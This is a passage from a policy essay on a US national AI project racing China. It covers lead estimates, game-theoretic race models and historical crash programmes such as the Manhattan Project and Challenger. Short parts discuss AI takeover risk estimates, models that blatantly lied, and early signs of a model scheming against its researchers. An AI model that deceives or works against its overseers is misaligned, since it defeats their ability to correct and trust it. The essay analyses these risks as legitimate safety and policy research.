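A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run many copies and people able to improve the model, so the project might pull ahead again. But it would have lost the months of lead it had set aside for safety. Project leaders should ask for two estimates of their lead, one that assumes the weights are safe and one that assumes the rival has them. If the project's security staff cannot rule out a theft, leaders should not plan on the longer estimate.

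### What a month of lead is worth

A lead in months shows little about how much better the leader's systems are, but it can be roughly converted using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a rival is L months behind and horizons double every d months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long. With d at 3.6, that is about 3.2 times for a six-month lag and about 10 times for a twelve-month lag. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, so a rival six months behind them would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours, and one a year behind would manage tasks of less than three.

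The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 3.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4.5 times | 3.3 times |

METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months, as *METR Time Horizons* recounts. The middle column matches Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which converted a lag of 4.4 months into a 1.74-fold difference in task length. At METR's newer rate, the same lag would be a 2.3-fold difference.

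The doubling time is the more reliable part of this calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on how long the tasks really take people. If that error affects both sides' models equally, it cancels out of the ratio, though the figures in hours would still be wrong.

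Models also have longer time horizons on tidy benchmark tasks than in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at an 80 per cent success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A leader whose models handle benchmark tasks three times as long as a rival's models can may have a much smaller advantage in a real research programme, and nobody knows how much military power either advantage would bring.

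Raschka and Epoch AI measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. A project's lead is how long the rival will take to get to where the leader is now, which equals the lag only if the rival moves at the leader's past pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. A rival whose AI is weaker at research might need a year to cover what took the leader six months, while a rival that had stolen the leader's methods might need only two months.

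### How governments and investors have misjudged rivals

The best-known American mistake about a rival's progress is the "missile gap". In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed Soviet lead in 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had satellite photographs and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now generally think the Soviet Union had about four at the time, while the United States already had dozens of missiles.

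The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build if the leadership chose to, and politicians treated it as a forecast of what the Soviets would build. Someone who concludes from China's chips and engineers that China is racing for superintelligence is also inferring intent from capability. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more bombers and missiles, tended to give the highest figures for Soviet forces, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones.

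DeepSeek R1 was a real system, but people disagreed about what it meant. The Chinese company released this reasoning model on 20 January 2025, and the reaction wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks, according to Gul. Part of the shock came from a reported training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek's technical report gave that figure for the final training run of V3, the earlier model on which R1 was built, and excluded earlier research and experiments. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order on AI, which had imposed safety requirements on developers.

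Later assessments of R1 are less favourable, though they don't agree. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, while on Raschka's index R1 trailed by twice as many days as Kimi K3.1 Pro did at release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, judged in August 2026 that R1 had done no economically valuable work but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were capable. People who panicked in January 2025 overrated R1, but it would have been a mistake to then dismiss later Chinese models as hype.

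### Who gains from a close race

Many people in Washington benefit when China looks close. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, which traced how the idea of an AI race with China spread. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to make the case for billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese military AI while they were winning Pentagon contracts. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

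None of this proves that the warnings were false or insincere. Transformer also has its own position. Its article draws on a paper that the article's author and editor helped write, and Transformer's main funder focuses on catastrophic risks. The article's best evidence is about what the Chinese state wants. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and in the five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI.

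One counterargument is that the competition is real whatever Beijing plans. Gul argues that China's many laboratories are each strong enough to change the economics of AI, and Volz and Metz report that both countries see the race as decisive for military and economic power. Both accounts can be right, because Chinese companies can be three months behind with their products while their government has no superintelligence project. An American project would still have to watch those companies, but it would be wrong to treat every new Kimi model as a step in a state plan.

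Other people gain from making the rival look weak or the danger small. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls "misguided". Inside a project, safety researchers who want a pause have a motive to believe the lead is long, and managers who want more money have a motive to believe it is short. People also exaggerate without a motive. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that the claim "China will assuredly catch us in AI" reaches more readers because it is a simple story.

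### Keeping the estimate away from the builders

One proposal is to have an office outside the project estimate the rival's position, with its own budget and its own access to the president and to whoever oversees safety. The project's managers could read the estimate and dispute it in writing, but could not edit it or decide who saw it. A loose precedent is the Defense Intelligence Agency, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set up in 1961 partly so that each armed service would no longer judge the threat that justified its own weapons.

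Separating the office from the project has a drawback, because the people who build frontier models are the best judges of whether a rival's claims are plausible. The office could employ some of them for fixed terms, or ask the project technical questions but draw its own conclusions. An independent assessment can still be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a competing assessment of Soviet forces. Its members were chosen for their hawkish views, and when they found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one in secret.

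The office should therefore have to make forecasts that someone can later check. It could predict when the rival's next model will appear and how it will score on private tests, then report its errors to everyone who relies on its work. It should also say how much of each estimate rests on released models, on chips and on secret sources. More accurate knowledge might not make the project safer, since in some formal models rivals take more risks when they know each other's positions. But leaders will probably act on some estimate of the rival's progress even if they don't commission one, and without such an office they would probably get it from the people asking for permission to go faster.

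## How much safety a lead buys

An estimate of the lead helps a project only if its leaders can work out how much safety work the lead allows. Aschenbrenner argues that the leading project can use part of its lead for safety, but this does not settle how much, because a rival may respond by cutting its own precautions. Several research groups have modelled such races mathematically. Nobody knows the right inputs for these models, so they cannot predict the chance of a disaster, but they help show what would push a project to take more risk.

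### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

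A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. A rival that accepts defeat gets (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. A rival that cuts its precautions just enough to win gets about s − Δ. It will accept defeat as long as

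(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so its safety level is its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (e), capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

In the model, a team with a lead of 0.4 could reach 40 per cent of complete safety and still draw level with a rival that took no precautions. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is then 60 per cent, and it rises to 80 per cent if the lead halves to 0.2. Halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead would, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent with a lead of 0.4 and 60 per cent with a lead of 0.2.

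When enmity is below 1, the leader can choose a safety level greater than its lead, because the rival takes precautions too. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the rival 0.4.

The formula is easier to use in months. The table shows its results for leads of nine and three months, roughly the range of current public estimates of the American lead, and for two guesses at the delay complete safety would require.

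| Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster if complete safety takes 12 months | If it takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 9 months | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 months | 1 | 75% | 92% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 50% | 83% |

The percentages themselves mean little, but comparing them is useful. Tripling the work alignment needs hurts a project with a nine-month lead as much as cutting its lead to three months, because both reduce the lead relative to the work it has to cover. If both happen, the lead adds almost no safety.

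Enmity is harder to estimate than a lead. The model defines it as how much worse a government thinks coming second would be than winning, divided by how much worse it thinks a disaster would be than winning. If a government thinks the loss from a disaster would be ten times the loss from coming second, its enmity is 0.1, and even a small lead is enough for complete safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought like that would have an enmity of 1 or more, and the model only covers values up to 1.

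In the model, adding teams also makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, which is an argument for a national project. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with five teams and 42 per cent with two. A government that merged its four leading companies to face one foreign rival would cut the number of teams from five to two. The merger would probably reduce the danger by less than it does in the model, because companies in one country are less hostile to each other than two rival states are. It could also raise enmity if it alarmed the foreign government.

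### Why knowing more can add to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information can increase the risk of disaster. In their example with two teams, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent if each team knows both teams' capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own.

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak. The winner is then rarely reckless, because both teams would have to be weak for that to happen. When both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, strong teams will also cut corners on safety if they are close. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add danger, so it has less reason to do so.

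In this model, public knowledge of teams' capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, cutting corners matters more than skill, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. In its model, a higher score only improves a state's odds, and a setting called decisiveness controls by how much. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is the more dangerous kind only above the level of decisiveness at which a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that level, luck plays a larger part and public knowledge makes the race safer, because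 states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that are close gain too little from cutting corners.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets nearer. Estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a faster programme would achieve. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of the route, and the United States sharply increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety then suffered, and cite the Trinity test, which went ahead although Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This is a weak example, because the physicists had calculated before the test that ignition was improbable. The general point is more convincing, and it implies that good intelligence about the rival would do the most harm near the end of the race,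 when a national project's leaders would want it most. They would do well to settle their safety commitments before they learn that the race is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the outcome. This seems realistic for AI, since a rival could lose control of a system while it was still behind. Each side then cuts its precautions further, because it carries the full burden of being careful but gets only part of the benefit.

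### When a longer lead makes the rival reckless

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a longer lead can do harm, which it never does in the 2013 model. The race runs over many rounds, and the two competing states gradually learn more about the technology. In each round a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. A state that knows enough can deploy the technology without any risk, so both have a reason to wait. The state that is behind has less reason to wait, because its rival will probably learn enough first.

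The trailing state's behaviour depends on how much it fears defeat and whether it has a realistic chance of winning. It holds back when enmity is moderate or its technology is too poor to win, and the race then becomes more dangerous if it catches up. When enmity is high and its technology is fairly good, it gambles. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is barely in contention and can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may then take more risk as well, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. Here the race becomes safer if the rival draws level, because the rival can then deploy equally powerful technology that it understands better.

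A project that extended its lead from three months to nine could therefore make a hostile and capable rival more dangerous. The Chinese laboratories fit the description of a capable rival fairly well. It is less clear how much the Chinese government would fear an American victory, but a public American drive for dominance could increase that fear.

Stafford and colleagues also show how progress on safety can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their strongest technology while one is ahead if each attempt to deploy it carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it. If researchers cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, each attempt becomes safer, but the overall danger rises because the states now make attempts they would have avoided. Larger improvements do reduce the overall danger. A project that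 shares safety research with its rival should therefore consider whether the rival would respond by deploying systems it would otherwise have held back. At high enmity, however, the rival may be deploying its most dangerous systems anyway, in which case any improvement helps.

### Would each side prefer to hold back?

The models so far assume that both sides want to build the technology and disagree only about who should have it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) questions whether a well-informed government would want to race at all. It accepts the main assumption made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this advantage makes racing irrational.

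If superintelligence could defeat any army, a nuclear-armed rival might go to war to stop the project. The government that built it would be at its mercy if it lost control. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would hold enough power to overthrow their own democracy. A project must get past all three dangers to win, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would be better off holding back. Here are their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first:

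| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side's best choice is to match the other, so they can settle into mutual restraint or a mutual race. If racing while the other side held back were worth 12 instead of 2, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back.

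The difference determines how much trust an agreement needs. Let p be the chance that China holds back. Holding back gives the United States 10p on average, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. With payoffs like these, even a fairly unreliable way of checking on the rival would be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also needs penalties that leave a cheater worse off.

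Leaders may nevertheless prefer to win alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, but some leaders also want dominance, or believe that their country would use it for everyone's good. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This suggests that he may value winning alone at more than 2, although a slogan is poor evidence of how a government would act on secret warnings from its own scientists.

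The argument depends on that number, which depends partly on how hard alignment is. A president might value sole victory at 15, mutual restraint at 10 and failure at 0. If the president thinks the project has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, racing alone is worth 12, more than mutual restraint, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If bad test results lower the chance to 60 per cent, racing alone is worth only 9, and the situation becomes a trust dilemma. To choose restraint, the president would still need to think China at least as likely as not to hold back. Evidence that alignment is hard can therefore make an agreement possible, if it reaches both governments and both believe it.

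*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both race if their leaders think losing control would do little harm compared with the benefits of victory, and both pause voluntarily if they think the harm would be very great. Between these extremes, the model produces a trust dilemma and a lopsided case in which the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind tries to overtake it.

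That last case should worry a national project most, because its restraint would give the rival an opportunity. The pressure to race is strongest when the two sides are almost level. Roussel and colleagues think conditions for a stable pause are limited now but improving, as experts and the public take the danger more seriously. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. They also have more evidence about public opinion than about what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

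Rendall and colleagues warn in their October 2026 paper that a country that starts a race may lose it, provoke a war, or win and lose control of what it has built. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine a state striking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The risk of an attack would grow if a rival could see that an American system was rapidly improving itself, or if the race aggravated the dispute over Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips is made. A government that dismisses superintelligence is less likely either to start a war over it or to prepare for losing control of it.

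Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a leader would use its advantage as Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade or force China to accept American safety rules. It also requires an American government that cares about such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Even cautious governments will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

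### One forecaster's numbers

None of these models gives a realistic probability of disaster for a particular lead. Greenblatt (2025) offers some personal estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which ranks the plans by how much political will they require. Each plan allows a different amount of time for safety work.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of slow, controlled development. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety. In Plan C, the leading AI company has only its own lead of two to nine months, which it uses to work on alignment before handing the work over to AI systems as safely as it can. In Plan D, a company's leaders have little interest in the problem, so a small team there does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a serious effort.

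Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. A critique by charbel raphael reports a figure of 13 per cent for Plan B. If these numbers are right, the first year or two of lead reduces the risk far more than the next eight. But the lower risk is not the effect of the lead alone, because a government that went to the trouble of securing a two-year lead for safety would presumably also spend more on safety research and listen more to its scientists.

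These are one person's judgements. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, and thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that he ranked second of 413 entries for AI forecasts in 2025. That is a good record, but the questions were short-term, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, takes a similar view of short leads. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he concludes that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

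A national project resembles Plan B, but charbel raphael doubts that the United States could have one to three years to spare with China so close. This doubt seems justified, since most public estimates put the American lead at three to nine months, within the two to nine months that Greenblatt assumes for Plan C, in which a company acts alone. To reach Plan B, a government would have to lengthen the lead, for example by tightening export controls or sabotaging the rival. Sabotage in particular would raise enmity, which in the race model reduces how much safety each month of lead provides, so a government could gain a year this way and be no safer.

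### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and learns nothing afterwards. In reality, a project would use its extra months to find out how to make its systems safe, and nobody knows how fast it would learn. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models safety as growing with time τ as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If a year of work gives an even chance of making the systems safe, six months gives a 29 per cent chance. If an even chance takes five years, six months gives only 7 per cent. The paper's main model assumes that both sides learn at the same fixed rate, so neither can improve its position by spending more on safety.

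*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models learning in more detail, for companies that share the risk of catastrophe. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, but a slower race also means more months with risky systems. In the model, three laboratories at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. One more month at that pace would lower the chance only to about 73 per cent. A common rule that slowed all three would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

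Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and does not present them as estimates. The contrast between laboratories acting alone and acting together is more informative. If one laboratory slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Also, because computing power keeps growing, halving the share of it that goes to capability research delays the end point by only about four months, from 18 to 22.

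If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Sharing everything would remove the reason to race, although merely knowing that a rival is close can make a race more dangerous. A national project is unlikely to share everything, since its purpose is to stay ahead.

A rival might steal the discoveries anyway. In the race model, a theft that erased the lead would also reduce the leader's safety to zero. Stafford and colleagues think bitter enemies may behave more carefully once they are level. But theft could also make a rival that was too weak to gamble strong enough to do so. Katzke and Futerman see risks in both weak and strong security, because a rival that can steal the work keeps pace and one that cannot has more reason to attack. Air-gapped computers and constant surveillance may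 also put off the researchers a project needs, and concentrating the project at a few protected sites makes it easier to destroy.

The largest omission from these models may be politics inside the project. They all treat a government or a company as a single player that weighs its own gains and losses. A national project would contain researchers, managers, military officers and politicians who disagree about the size of the lead and have different things to lose. A manager who slows the project to take precautions will have to answer for it if the rival wins, while one who skips them may be promoted if nothing goes wrong. A project with a long lead could therefore take as many risks as one that was only just ahead.

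## How a government project comes to cut corners

If a government merged its leading AI companies into one project, they would no longer have to race each other. But the project would still have a foreign rival, and the government would probably have justified the merger by promising to beat it. Officials in earlier crash programmes worked under similar pressure, and some, but not all, let it change how much risk they accepted.

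### Whether one project faces less pressure than several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still compete and a government could instead restrain several companies through regulation. Companies also compete on safety to some extent, and a merger would end that competition. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

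A government project could slow the race with China or speed it up. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might merge its own companies, try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a longer lead may be politically harder to use for a pause. If a president has told voters that the project exists to beat China, stopping it for six months would look like giving up.

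Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. Readers who think the risk is much higher will care more about how a single project would affect racing.

Some of those readers replied in the online discussion, *Should there be just one western AGI project*. One compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains a few disastrous ones. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one of five projects builds one is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent, even if none of them races. The figure would be lower if the projects used similar methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

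One of the two authors answered that a single careful laboratory might save the rest by sharing a working alignment method or by proving that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. After several companies had released models that blatantly lied, the author conceded part of the point and guessed that two projects were better than either one or six. The author did not expect an ordinary government-led project to behave much better than the companies.

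A single project has the clear advantage that fewer people need to agree before it can stop. Another commenter added that if its researchers saw early signs of a model scheming, or secretly working against them, they could investigate without a domestic competitor overtaking them. However, Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on another copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, argued that one project would probably be run less well than the best of several companies, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and faulty training runs. Bad management might slow the project and so allow more time, but it would also make the safety work worse.

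The purpose of the project probably matters more than the number of organisations. A government could centralise AI to make it safe, and its project would have the power to stop and a reason to do so. Hadshar and Davidson think a project to beat China is much more likely, given how American politicians already talk. The leaders of that project could also stop, but they would have a strong reason to continue.

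### When the original reason disappears

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project did not slow down, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff never worked harder to finish quickly than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb in August.

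The United States was still at war with Japan, which gave its leaders a reason to continue, but not the reason that had persuaded many of the scientists to join. The money already spent also made it hard to stop. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that a failed project would face relentless investigation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* puts the project's cost at about $30 billion in today's money, and notes that investors have promised $100 billion to $500 billion for Stargate, a private American data-centre programme. Officials who had spent that much on a national AI project would find it even harder to explain stopping.

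Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence over such projects, but the evidence from 1944 and 1945 suggests they have less. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. He later recalled that colleagues who stayed wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped to save American lives in the Pacific or feared for their careers. Security officers had compiled a false file on him as a suspected Soviet spy, and he had to agree not to tell anyone at the laboratory why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his resignation gave his colleagues no reason to reconsider staying.

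Scientists in Chicago, who had finished most of their share of the work, objected more openly. By then Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, and on 1 June 1945 it recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Ten days later the Franck Report, by James Franck and six colleagues, proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. It predicted that a surprise attack would set off an arms race. The committee's four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer among them, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee kept its recommendation. Oppenheimer later admitted that the four had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan.

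Leo Szilard then organised a petition, dated 17 July, the day after the first test. He and 69 others asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. They sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

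Another opinion article in Common Dreams blames wartime secrecy for suppressing dissent. Secrecy explains Rotblat's silence better than it explains the fate of the Franck Report, which the committee's advisers did consider. The Chicago scientists had a way to object, but everyone who judged their objections had already accepted the plan or was responsible for carrying it out. Szilard had been far more influential in August 1939, when he helped Albert Einstein write the letter that brought the idea of a bomb to Roosevelt's attention.

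If the leaders of a national AI project hear that the rival is further behind than they thought and keep the same schedule, the project may be going the same way. They could guard against this by writing down at the start what news about the rival would justify slowing down. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants them to plan from the beginning what they would do after winning. Without such a plan, staying ahead can become a reason to continue indefinitely.

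### Who accepts a small chance of catastrophe

The calculations behind Trinity, the first atomic test, do not support the popular story that physicists in a hurry knowingly accepted a small chance of destroying the world. Teller first raised the fear at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy they released might make the surrounding nitrogen fuse as well. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely.

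Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, based largely on work done before the test. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Such a fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so air is safe as long as

losses / gains > 1.

They deliberately assumed that nitrogen would react far more easily than anyone expected. Even then the ratio never fell below about 1.6, and it came that close to 1 only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

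Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. This is the only numerical limit anyone has attached to the decision to go ahead, and it comes from his memory 17 years later. Bethe rejected the account, and nobody has found a calculation that produced the figure. The physicists had good grounds for going ahead, but a handful of people inside a secret project made a decision that concerned everyone on Earth.

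Good physicists can also overlook something. In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, designers from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An estimate of a very small risk therefore has to include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it does, the true risk is about

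1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000,

which is 10,000 times the stated figure. People who write a safety case for an advanced AI have no law of physics to compare with the one for radiation losses, so their chance of a serious mistake is far higher than one in 1,000. A project should distrust any figure for acceptable risk if nobody can say who chose it, when, and on what evidence.

Time pressure did affect how the project handled fallout from the Trinity test. Truman had postponed the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill so that the test could come first, and Oppenheimer testified that the project was under incredible pressure to finish in time. The test took place on 16 July, a few hours after a thunderstorm. Groves's staff had teams ready to evacuate people in the path of the fallout, but did not warn local residents beforehand, and moved nobody even when monitors found high radiation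 near some ranches. Within a week Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, advised that any similar test needed a site with nobody living within about 150 miles. The project's leaders took less care over fallout, which mainly endangered strangers, than the physicists had taken over a danger that would have killed them all.

### When the burden of proof moves

Engineers normally have to show that a risky step is safe before it goes ahead. Under a deadline, managers may start asking them to prove that it is unsafe instead. If the evidence is unclear, a step that would have been stopped under the original rule can then go ahead without managers openly lowering any standard.

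Repeated success can cause this change gradually. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the Apollo 1 astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Technicians had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

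President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, and the schedule was tight. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished. An executive at General Electric had warned NASA about the danger of fire in September 1966. But NASA had used pure oxygen on all 16 of its earlier crewed spaceflights without a fire, a record that seemed reassuring but was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried a one in six chance of fire, the chance of 16 in a row without one would still have been about 5 per cent.

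During the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, the burden of proof shifted in a single evening. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA to postpone the next morning's launch. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and the overnight forecast was well below freezing.

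NASA's managers disputed the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. When Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice.

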